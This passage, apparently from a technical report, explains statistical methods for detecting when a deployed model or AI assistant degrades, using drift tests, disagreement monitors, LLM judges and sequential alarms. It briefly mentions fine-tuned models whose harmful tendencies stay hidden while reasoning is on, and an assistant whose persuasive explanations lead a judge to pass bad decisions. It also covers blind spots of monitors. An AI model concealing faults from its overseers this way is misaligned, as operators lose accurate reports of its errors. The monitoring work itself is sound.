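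$D$ therefore helps staff choose what to inspect. Both versions made the same decision on 970 of the retailer's requests, so those requests can't account for any difference in accuracy. Staff need to check only the other 30. If they find 18 new errors and 12 corrections, accuracy has fallen by 0.6 percentage points. If most of the new errors involve damaged goods, the retailer could send requests about damaged goods to staff. Abbas and colleagues stress that a value of $D$ above zero is not a failure, since an update may improve outcomes.

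An update that raises a model's average accuracy can still make it fail tasks it used to complete. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small open models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. The researchers also tried to predict which answers would get worse, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved, but no signal worked best for every task and update.

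Before interpreting $D$, an operator needs to know how often two runs of the same version give different outcomes. If the assistant approves a borderline request 80 per cent of the time, two runs will differ on it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 per cent. On a set of opinion questions, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice and found that 2.8 per cent of answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the two versions, 27 per cent of answers differed, far more than randomness would explain. The misrouting in August 2025 would have been much harder to detect this way, because at first it could have changed no more than 0.8 per cent of outcomes.

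Kaplan (2026) calls this comparison of a model with itself a "null test" in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The paper's experiments concern harmful tendencies, not competence, but they reveal a problem for any comparison of versions. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour steadily worsened as the share of harmful advice grew. An operator who compares versions only at the default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when someone later turns reasoning down to save time or money.

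The statistic also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the retailer records only "approve" or "refuse", $D$ is zero when the updated system approves the same requests but pays out twice the correct amount. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend combining $D$ with a task-specific check of whether the answers are correct.

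## What can be learned without knowing which outputs are correct?

Comparing two versions request by request narrows down what staff must check, but checking still requires the right answer, which often nobody knows yet. Fraud disputes take 30 to 180 days to settle, and a lender may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repays, according to Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). In the meantime, changes in the inputs or outputs are often used as a proxy for performance, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies. An operator can infer something about competence from such changes only by making assumptions about the missing answers.

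### Testing whether the inputs have changed

For a single number, such as the value of a purchase, a common measure is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of old requests worth $x$ or less, and $F_2(x)$ the same share for new requests. The distance is the largest gap between them at any value:

$$D_{KS} = \max_x \left|F_1(x) - F_2(x)\right|.$$

Suppose 60 per cent of requests used to concern purchases of £50 or less, and now 45 per cent do. If the gap is no wider at any other purchase value, the distance is 0.15. With 100 requests from each period, chance alone produces a distance above 0.19 about one time in 20, so a distance of 0.15 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 requests from each, that limit falls to 0.06, so the retailer can conclude that the mix of purchases has changed.

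Banks often use the *population stability index* (PSI), which works on categories or on numbers sorted into bins. If $p_i$ is the old share of cases in bin $i$ and $q_i$ the new share, then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

When complex refund requests rise from 10 to 40 per cent of the total, the index is

$$(0.9-0.6)\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + (0.1-0.4)\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54.$$

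*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the usual rule of thumb that a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. It also cites the main criticism of this rule, that it ignores the number of cases and bins. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) builds on a result that takes both into account. With $B$ bins and samples of $n$ and $m$ cases from an unchanged population, the index behaves approximately like a chi-squared variable with $B-1$ degrees of freedom, multiplied by $1/n + 1/m$. With ten bins and 200 cases in each sample, it will therefore exceed 0.1 about 35 per cent of the time even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 cases in each sample, any value above 0.0034 is statistically significant.

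Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases per sample and at least five expected cases in every bin. Sparse bins cause problems because the index contains a ratio. If gift card purchases rise from 0.1 to 4 per cent of requests, that bin alone adds 0.14 to the index. An empty bin makes the index undefined. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single such bin can dominate the total and cause a false alarm.

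Both measures examine one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features combine, for example when expensive purchases and late returns are each as common as before but now tend to occur together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance cannot be extended beyond two features. Other distances work with many features but take too long to compute on very large datasets, so Tan and colleagues split the data into batches and compare the distances between them.

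Alternatively, an engineer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The engineer mixes equal numbers of old and new requests, trains the classifier on part of the mixture, and tests it on the rest. If the two periods are alike, the classifier will get about 500 of 1,000 test requests right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so 560 correct is strong evidence of a change. The best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+TV)$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance between old and new inputs. For the refund desk's shift towards complex requests, $TV$ is 0.3, so the best classifier using only the type of request would be right 65 per cent of the time.

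The classifier also helps explain a shift, because an engineer can read the requests it most confidently identifies as new. If they all mention sofas, the retailer has found the cause. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found, in experiments on images, that such classifiers were useful for describing shifts and judging whether they did harm. For detection alone, the best method was to pass the images through an already trained classifier and run statistical tests on its outputs.

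### Detectable shifts that do no harm

With enough data, these tests detect shifts too small to matter. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored three sales-forecasting models at IBM in March 2022. One dataset had 332,000 cases in each sample, so any Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance above 0.0033 was significant. On 20 March, the distance between that model's forecasts in training and in use was 0.065, about 20 times that threshold, but the model's errors had barely changed. Every such test in the study gave a highly significant result, though none was operationally meaningful. But the observations covered at most a few weeks and no model got worse, so the study can't show whether the tests would have given warning of a real failure.

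Using the size of the shift instead of its significance doesn't solve the problem, because harm depends on which cases have become more common and how much error the operator accepts. On the refund desk, accuracy falls below 90 per cent when complex requests pass about 29 per cent of the total, and the PSI is then 0.24. If the retailer required 94 per cent, the shift would become harmful at a PSI of 0.017, which counts as no change under the rule of thumb. If 85 per cent were enough, the PSI could reach 0.75 without harm.

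*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detection methods on X-rays from the period when COVID-19 appeared, and found that a model's performance was a poor guide to whether its inputs had drifted. A test on inputs also answers only the first of three questions that *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* distinguishes about a shift in chest X-rays: whether a monitor can detect it, whether it affects anything relevant to the diagnosis, and whether it makes the diagnosis worse.

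### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Many models attach a probability to each answer. A model is *calibrated* if these probabilities match its results, so that it is right on 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The average confidence of a calibrated model is then an estimate of its accuracy:

$$\hat{C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence on case $i$. If the refund assistant's confidence matches its accuracy on both routine and complex requests, its average confidence will fall in line with its accuracy as complex requests become more common, and nobody has to check a decision.

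A variant called average thresholded confidence doesn't need the model's probabilities to be right. The operator uses checked results to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy on the new data. The method still assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same.

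That assumption can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent confident on gift card requests but right on only 20 per cent of them. If gift card requests grow to a fifth of the total and the mix of other requests stays as it was at launch, true accuracy falls to about 80 per cent while average confidence stays at 95 per cent. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that models calibrated on old inputs frequently lose their calibration on shifted ones. The usual repair is to recalibrate on old cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. This can correct for a change in the mix of routine and complex requests, but it can't help with furniture requests if none of the old cases were about furniture.

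*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes a more cautious fix. The operator measures how far each new input lies from the training data, counts every input beyond a limit as an error, and applies the confidence estimate to the rest. If 100 of 1,000 requests are too far away and average confidence on the other 900 is 0.95, the estimated accuracy is 85.5 per cent. This estimate is too low if the model handles the distant requests well, but the method prevents unjustified confidence on unfamiliar inputs from inflating it. The distance check won't catch a gift card request that looks almost identical to an ordinary one.

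*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that accepts several kinds of confidence score and gave stable estimates in most of its developers' trials. The developers recommend using it alongside ordinary validation, as an aid that can "inform, rather than by itself guarantee" safe deployment.

Other methods don't rely on the model's confidence and make different assumptions. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test that monitors estimated errors and aims to raise an alarm only when they increase, so it can ignore harmless shifts. The test controls the rate of false alarms, but its estimates come from a separately trained model, which can also go out of date. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the frequency of each correct answer to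 change along with the inputs, provided that only a few input features shift.

In *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025) treat the deployed model's most confident answers as correct. They retrain a small model on those answers and recommend replacing the deployed model when the small model's learning scores differ enough from those on the original data. On two wireless-network tasks, their two detectors scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines missed changes and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The changes in those trials came from new kinds of case, which altered both the inputs and the correct answers. If a deployed model were confidently wrong on familiar-looking inputs, it would supply wrong answers for the retraining.

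### Disagreement among plausible models

Several models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different answers on other inputs. If they begin to disagree about new inputs, the training data did not determine how to handle those inputs, and the deployed model's answers are less trustworthy. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), that uses this disagreement to trigger an alarm.

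1. **Train.** Engineers build the model with a special last layer. For each input, this layer produces a probability distribution over the scores of the possible answers instead of one fixed set of scores. Drawing from the distribution many times gives many plausible predictors. The deployed model's answer comes from their average.
2. **Calibrate.** Engineers draw a batch of $m$ familiar cases that they did not use in training, and compare $K$ plausible predictors with the deployed model. They record the disagreement rate of the predictor that disagrees most:

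$$\phi = \max_{k \le K}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\right].$$

Here $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is predictor $k$'s answer to case $i$, $\bar y_i$ is the deployed model's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when they differ. Repeating this on many batches shows how large $\phi$ normally gets.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor computes $\phi$ the same way for each new batch and raises an alarm if it reaches the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the recorded values, where $\alpha$ is the accepted false-alarm rate.

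Suppose the retailer uses batches of 50 requests and sets $\alpha$ at 0.10. In 90 per cent of batches of familiar requests, the predictor that differs most from the assistant does so on fewer than eight decisions. If a new batch containing furniture produces 13 differences, the alarm goes off. Nobody has to check a decision for this to happen. The monitor also no longer needs the training data, which for a hospital may be too sensitive to keep on the machine that runs the model.

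Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets where performance is known to drop: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newer version of a standard collection of photographs, and slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the change, first with 10 new cases and then with 50, at $\alpha = 0.10$.

| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Lymph nodes |
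|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |
| Detectron | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| Deep ensemble | 13%, 64% | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% |
| Classifier telling old inputs from new | 15%, 98% | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% |

Detectron also measures disagreement, but it needs the training data and has to fine-tune models on the new cases. It generally did better than D3M with 50 cases, so D3M's main advantage is convenience. The input classifier was the best method on heart disease with 50 cases but almost useless on the photographs, where the change was subtle. D3M's results were erratic. On heart disease, its average detection rate fell from 38 to 25 per cent when the batch grew from 10 to 20 cases, and individual runs varied widely.

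To measure false alarms, the researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on later six-month periods. Performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the rival methods. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included older patients. Performance dropped clearly, and every method detected the change, so D3M's advantage in this hospital was in raising fewer false alarms when the shift was harmless. Even so, a monitor that checks a batch every week at $\alpha = 0.10$ will raise about five false alarms a year, which is a burden if each one leads to a full re-test.

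The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M on yes-or-no tasks and assume that the correct answer to each input has not changed. If the shift does not increase disagreement, the false-alarm rate stays close to $\alpha$, given enough training data. If the shift increases the maximum disagreement enough, the alarm goes off with high probability. But if the plausible predictors already disagree as much on familiar inputs as they ever do on new ones, the chance of detection is little higher than the false-alarm rate, however many new cases arrive. Such high disagreement on familiar inputs is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

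Rising disagreement also doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues offer a lemma linking the two, but it applies only if disagreement rises by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is a bound on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and $\epsilon$ is the model's error on familiar data. Total variation is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of inputs. The inputs on which two predictors disagree form one such set, so disagreement can't rise by more than $\kappa$, and no real shift meets the condition. The case for treating disagreement as a sign of lost accuracy therefore rests on the experiments.

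Disagreement also fails to reveal errors when all the plausible predictors make the same mistake. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that agreement can even rise while predictions are consistently wrong. It proposes comparing the deployed model with a broadly trained one, whose mistakes may be different, but this helps only to the extent that they are.

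### Why a pure rule shift is invisible

All these methods use only the inputs and the system's responses to them. A short argument proves that no such method can detect a rule shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

1. Imagine two worlds, A and B. Requests arrive with the same distribution $P(X)$ in both, and the same assistant handles them. In A, the return period is 60 days. In B, the retailer has cut it to 30 without telling the assistant.
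2. Let $Z$ be everything the monitor records: inputs, decisions, confidence scores, disagreement among predictors, and so on. All of it depends only on the requests, the assistant, the monitor's own calculations and random numbers. None of these differ between A and B, so $Z$ has the same distribution in both.
3. An alarm rule $a$ is a function of $Z$. It follows that

$$\Pr\nolimits_A[a(Z) = \text{alarm}] = \Pr\nolimits_B[a(Z) = \text{alarm}].$$

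A monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate in world A will therefore detect the new policy in world B 5 per cent of the time, no better than sounding the alarm at random. Collecting more data or combining several monitors doesn't help. The proof is the same however large the loss, even if the new rule makes every decision wrong. This limit is stricter than the separation theorem, which concerned tests that omit something present in later use, because it applies even to a monitor that examines every request the assistant ever receives.

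The proof also implies that any information that depends on the rule would help, such as the policy's version number or a customer's successful appeal. In practice, a rule shift may also come with an input shift. If the retailer announces the 30-day limit, fewer customers will ask for refunds on day 45, and a test on inputs may detect the change. The test would be detecting the customers' reaction, so it would miss the rule shift if they had not heard about the new limit.

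Some input shifts can also be hidden from a monitor because of the score it uses. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a massive shift that leaves the distribution of one monitor's scores unchanged. A monitor using a different score could still detect that shift, but no score will reveal a pure rule shift.

### A demonstration on 1.37 million loans

Solozobov demonstrated the limit in April 2026 with loans made through Lending Club, an American lending platform, between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict default and applied it to the loans from each later year. He then used four monitors to compare each year with 2008: the PSI of the model's scores, the PSI of the borrowers' features, the uncertainty of the predictions, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between confidence scores.

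He then added noise to three of the borrowers' features, reversed the recorded outcome of some loans, or did both. Reversing an outcome turns a repaid loan into a default or vice versa, so it imitates a rule shift. The results for 2013 are typical.

| Change to the 2013 data | PSI of scores | PSI of features | Distance between confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.406 |
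| Noise in features | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes reversed | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.380 |
| 25% of outcomes reversed only | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.406 |

Reversing the outcomes alone did not change any metric in any of the ten years, and reversing them in addition to the noise had no further effect. An earlier study by Solozobov on online payment fraud found the same pattern. This result was certain in advance because none of the four monitors uses the outcomes. Solozobov therefore presents it as a check that no information about outcomes had leaked into the monitors, and he recommends regular audits with checked results to catch changes the monitors cannot detect.

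The unaltered data are more informative about everyday monitoring. The features had a PSI above 0.5 by 2009, and from 2012 onwards all four monitors exceeded their thresholds every year as borrowers and lending standards changed, so the deliberate damage could not trigger any more alarms. The combined alarm score differed between the original and altered data only in 2011. In 2013, adding noise made the confidence scores slightly closer to those from 2008 than the scores on the unaltered data were. The long comparison with a model from 2008 is a stress test, and a lender that regularly retrained its model and reset the reference data would see fewer alarms. It would still need to know whether the model worked in each new reference period.

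### Applying these methods to free text

A refund decision is a yes or a no, but many language models write open-ended replies to open-ended requests. To compare two sets of requests, an operator can convert each request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance between the sets. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this for requests sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small models on requests and replies from one period, group of users or place. GPT-4o then judged whether each of these models gave better replies than a matched model trained on requests like those in the test.

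| What differed | Similarity of requests | Lost to the matched model | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

On this scale, 1 means identical, and random samples of the same requests scored 0.96. As more time passed between training and use, similarity fell and losses rose. Across the three kinds of change, however, the size of the shift was a poor guide to the losses. Requests from different user groups were the most alike, yet the losses were about as heavy as between places. The design may explain part of the contrast, because the matched model's data in the comparison over time also covered the earlier months. The losses are shares of head-to-head comparisons, so 87 per cent doesn't mean that the model failed on 87 per cent of requests.

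An operator who wants to estimate the loss of accuracy from the size of a shift therefore has to learn how the two are related for that task. *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (2026) does this for models that turn questions into database queries. Its system, FusionSQL, uses many artificial sets of questions for which the correct queries are available. It learns how accuracy on these sets varies with how far they differ from the training data, and then predicts accuracy on a new set from the shift alone. The method assumes that real changes affect accuracy in the same way as the artificial ones.

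Confidence is also harder to define for text. The probabilities of individual tokens measure how predictable the wording is, so they can be high even when the answer is factually wrong. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses checked answers from one to four sets of questions to learn how the spread of these probabilities relates to correctness, then applies the result to new sets. The method assumes that this relationship carries over from one subject to another.

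There is evidence that predictions of correctness often become less accurate in a new domain. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) tested *probes*, small models that predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is right. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the paper's own probe lost 0.13 outside its training domain, and a probe of the model's hidden states lost 0.30. Training hardly helped outside the original domain, since a plain average of the same internal signals did just as well there. Customers of a closed API can't use probes because they can't see the model's internal activity.

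A customer can always ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement in place of correctness to calibrate a model's confidence. When the method was calibrated on mathematics problems in some languages and tested on others, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. The paper acknowledges that the method's mathematical guarantee no longer holds when the test questions differ in kind from the calibration questions. A second version did worse than raw probabilities when it was calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. This use of agreement also assumes that a model's errors are inconsistent, but an assistant may give the same wrong answer about gift cards every time.

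Many operators instead have a second language model judge the outputs. The judge makes mistakes too, but an operator who has measured them can correct for them. Let $s$ be the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes and $w$ the share of unacceptable ones that it passes. If it passes a share $r$ of all outputs, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{r - w}{s - w}.$$

Suppose the retailer's judge passes 90 per cent of acceptable decisions and 30 per cent of unacceptable ones. If it passes 81 per cent of this month's decisions, the estimated share of acceptable decisions is (0.81 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 85 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that this method assumes the judge's pass rates for acceptable and unacceptable outputs stay the same from month to month, even if true accuracy changes. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by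 Betting on Predictions* (2026) likewise requires a judge that compares two models to be equally accurate on the outputs of both.

An update to the assistant can break this assumption. The new version might explain its bad decisions more persuasively, so that the judge now passes half of them. If its true accuracy is 85 per cent, the pass rate is then 84 per cent, and the formula overestimates accuracy at 90 per cent.

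A judge can detect a rule shift only if its instructions contain the new rule. If they still give the 60-day limit, it will pass the assistant's day-45 approvals, and its verdicts would be identical in worlds A and B. With the current policy in its instructions, it can identify those approvals as errors. The retailer would still need staff to check a sample of decisions to measure $s$ and $w$, and to repeat this whenever the assistant, the judge or the policy changes.

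## How many checked results are needed before raising an alarm?

Inputs, confidence scores and AI judges can all mislead an operator, so staff eventually have to check whether the system's outputs are right. Checking takes time and money, but a few checked results prove little. The number needed depends mainly on how small a drop in performance the operator wants to detect and how many false alarms it can accept.

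### Comparing two test scores

Suppose an operator wants to know whether an update has cut accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent, a drop similar in size to the one that made Anthropic withdraw an instruction from Claude Code. By the usual convention, the operator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants 80 per cent *power*, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop if it is real. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks needed as

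$$N = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)-2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution for the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If each version gets a separate random set of tasks, $\rho$ is zero, $\sigma^2$ is 0.16 + 0.177, and the operator needs about 2,940 tasks per version. Detecting a drop half as large would take about 11,500 per version, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

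The operator usually needs fewer tasks if both versions run on the same ones. Two versions of a model tend to fail the same tasks, so the correlation between their results, $\rho$, is positive. At a correlation of 0.5, the operator needs about 1,470 tasks. Kotawala made 40 comparisons between open models on public benchmarks and found that pairing the results typically cut the number of tasks needed by a factor of 2.15.

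*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the test Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, which counts only the tasks on which the two versions disagree. If neither version is better, each disagreement is as likely to be a new error as a correction. In the earlier refund example, staff found 18 new errors and 12 corrections. Two equally good versions would produce at least 18 new errors in 30 disagreements about 18 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a loss. The retailer would need at least 20 new errors among the 30 for that probability to fall below 5 per cent.

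With enough tasks, this test can detect very small losses. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 tasks and found a statistically significant drop of 0.3 percentage points in a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The evidence was borderline, because the drop was not significant at the 5 per cent level under one of their three ways of combining the benchmarks. When they reran an unchanged model on other hardware and with other serving software, between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of results flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy.

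To save money, they suggest dropping tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times on 12,032 questions and removed those whose result never varied. That nearly halved the set but kept more than 85 per cent of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Accuracy on the trimmed set is no longer meaningful, and the set could miss a new fault on tasks that the old version always got right.

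These sample sizes assume that tasks are independent, which they often are not. Kotawala describes two models 6.6 percentage points apart on a test covering 14 subjects. Under the basic formula, 432 questions were enough to separate them. But the gap came largely from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621. Similarly, 1,000 refund requests about one faulty sofa contain much less information than 1,000 requests about different products.

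Pairing also requires tasks that both versions can attempt, so it suits a fixed test set. Customers' requests change from year to year, so a live sample has to be compared with an older sample or with a fixed standard. Using a fixed standard requires fewer results, because chance affects only the new sample. If the standard is 80 per cent, the operator needs about 1,440 live results to detect a fall to 77 per cent.

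### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

These numbers apply only if the operator runs the test once. If it runs a fresh test every month, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent. With weekly tests it is 93 per cent. Pooling all the results so far each time makes this risk grow more slowly, but an operator who keeps testing will eventually get a false alarm.

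Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried a common method of repeating an ordinary statistical test on the most recent results whenever a new one arrives. It raised false alarms on 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed, and on 67 per cent of such streams in a second dataset.

One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among all the looks, giving later ones ever smaller shares. Under one such scheme, the twelfth look gets only 0.02 per cent, so raising an alarm at that point requires far stronger evidence. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that these corrections demand more evidence than necessary because they ignore how much successive tests overlap.

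Sequential methods account for repeated looks at the results. Many of them work like a bet. The monitor starts with £1 and bets on each checked result, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. Nobody can expect to make money in a fair game, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. If the monitor raises an alarm only at £20, the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often the operator looks. These methods need a larger sample. At the benchmark size Kotawala examined, a test that stays valid at every look needed about 2.15 times as many tasks as a test carried out only once.

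### The cumulative-sum rule

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and is one of the standard ways to detect a change in a stream of results. Suppose the refund assistant normally makes errors on 5 per cent of requests, and the retailer wants to know if that rate doubles. Each checked result is evidence for one rate or the other. An error is twice as likely at the higher rate, and a success is slightly less likely. CUSUM adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

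$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad \ell_n = \begin{cases} \ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 & \text{for an error} \\ \ln(0.90/0.95) = -0.054 & \text{for a success.} \end{cases}$$

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the total falls by an average of 0.017 per result, so it keeps returning to zero. At 10 per cent, it rises by an average of 0.021. The total cannot go below zero, because a long run of good results could then offset later errors and hide a change.

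The retailer raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.21, false alarms will be at least 10,000 checked results apart on average. After a real change, the average delay is about 450 results, which is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per result. A particularly bad run triggers the alarm sooner, since 20 errors in 100 results are enough to take the total from zero past the threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), reports that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms.

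If staff check 1 per cent of requests, a delay of 450 checked results means the assistant will have served about 45,000 customers by the time the alarm goes off. That takes a month and a half at 1,000 requests a day. Over that period, the assistant makes about 4,500 errors, half of them because of the change. False alarms would occur at most about once every 1,000 days on average.

Lowering the threshold to 6.91 would cut the retailer's delay only from about 450 results to 335, and would allow false alarms ten times as often. Checking 5 per cent of requests instead of 1 per cent shortens the delay much more, from about 45,000 requests to 9,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) extends the logarithmic relationship between delay and false alarms to any fixed rise in an average, but finds that delays lengthen as the rise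 gets smaller. Even a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 5 to 6 per cent would need about 9,300 checked results, or 930,000 requests at the 1 per cent checking rate.

The retailer also has to specify both error rates in advance. If the rate rises only to 7 per cent, a CUSUM designed to detect a rate of 10 per cent still tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm may take a very long time. If the normal rate was really 6 per cent, false alarms will be more frequent than calculated.

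### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that avoids these assumptions. It uses a *confidence sequence*, a set of bounds that an operator can recalculate after every result. A 95 per cent confidence sequence has at least a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once, whereas an ordinary 95 per cent interval has that chance only at one sample size fixed in advance.

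Before deployment, the operator tests the system and calculates an upper bound $U$ on its error rate. During use, it maintains a lower bound $L_t$ on the current error rate. It also chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest increase it will accept, and raises an alarm only if

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

If the true error rate stays within the tolerance, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen $\delta$, such as 5 per cent. The test is therefore unlikely to raise an alarm over an input shift that does not change accuracy. It can also detect a rule shift, because it uses checked results.

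Podkopaev and Ramdas tried it on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They distorted the images in several ways, and only moving the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful. To a person, that is arguably the mildest distortion. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

The weaker assumptions make the test slower. Suppose the retailer found 50 errors in 1,000 requests before launch. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 6.5 per cent, and a tolerance of 2 points puts the alarm line at 8.5 per cent. If the true rate rises to 10 per cent, an ordinary interval would need about 1,500 results for its lower end to be above that line half the time. A confidence sequence is wider, so it would need more. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm line would be at 11.5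 per cent, and the test would almost certainly never raise an alarm even though the error rate had doubled.

Conditions may change gradually, so one version of the test monitors the average error rate since deployment. A long good record can then hide a recent problem. After 10,000 checked results at 5 per cent, a rise to 10 per cent would take more than 23,000 further results to bring the average up to 8.5 per cent. To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has at most a probability $\delta$ of a false alarm, false alarms will be at least $1/\delta$ steps apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a different method, whose expected delay shortens as the rise in error grows.

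### Where checked results come from

Some answers become available on their own, but only after a delay. The test for harmful shift can take these late answers in batches, but any alarm will still be delayed. A lender that relies on repayments, for example, keeps lending while it waits for them. Early outcomes can also mislead, because a borrower can default on a three-year loan in the third month but will rarely have repaid it by then. The lender should therefore compare loans of the same age. It never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

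Complaints arrive sooner than checked results and help to find cases worth investigating, but they are a biased sample and so a poor way to estimate an error rate. Suppose the refund assistant wrongly refuses 25 customers in every 1,000 and wrongly pays another 25. Four in ten of those wrongly refused complain, and nobody complains about an undeserved refund, so the retailer gets ten complaints. If an update doubles the number of undeserved refunds, errors rise from 50 to 75 but complaints stay at ten. If the retailer adds a large "complain" button, complaints may double although the assistant is no worse.

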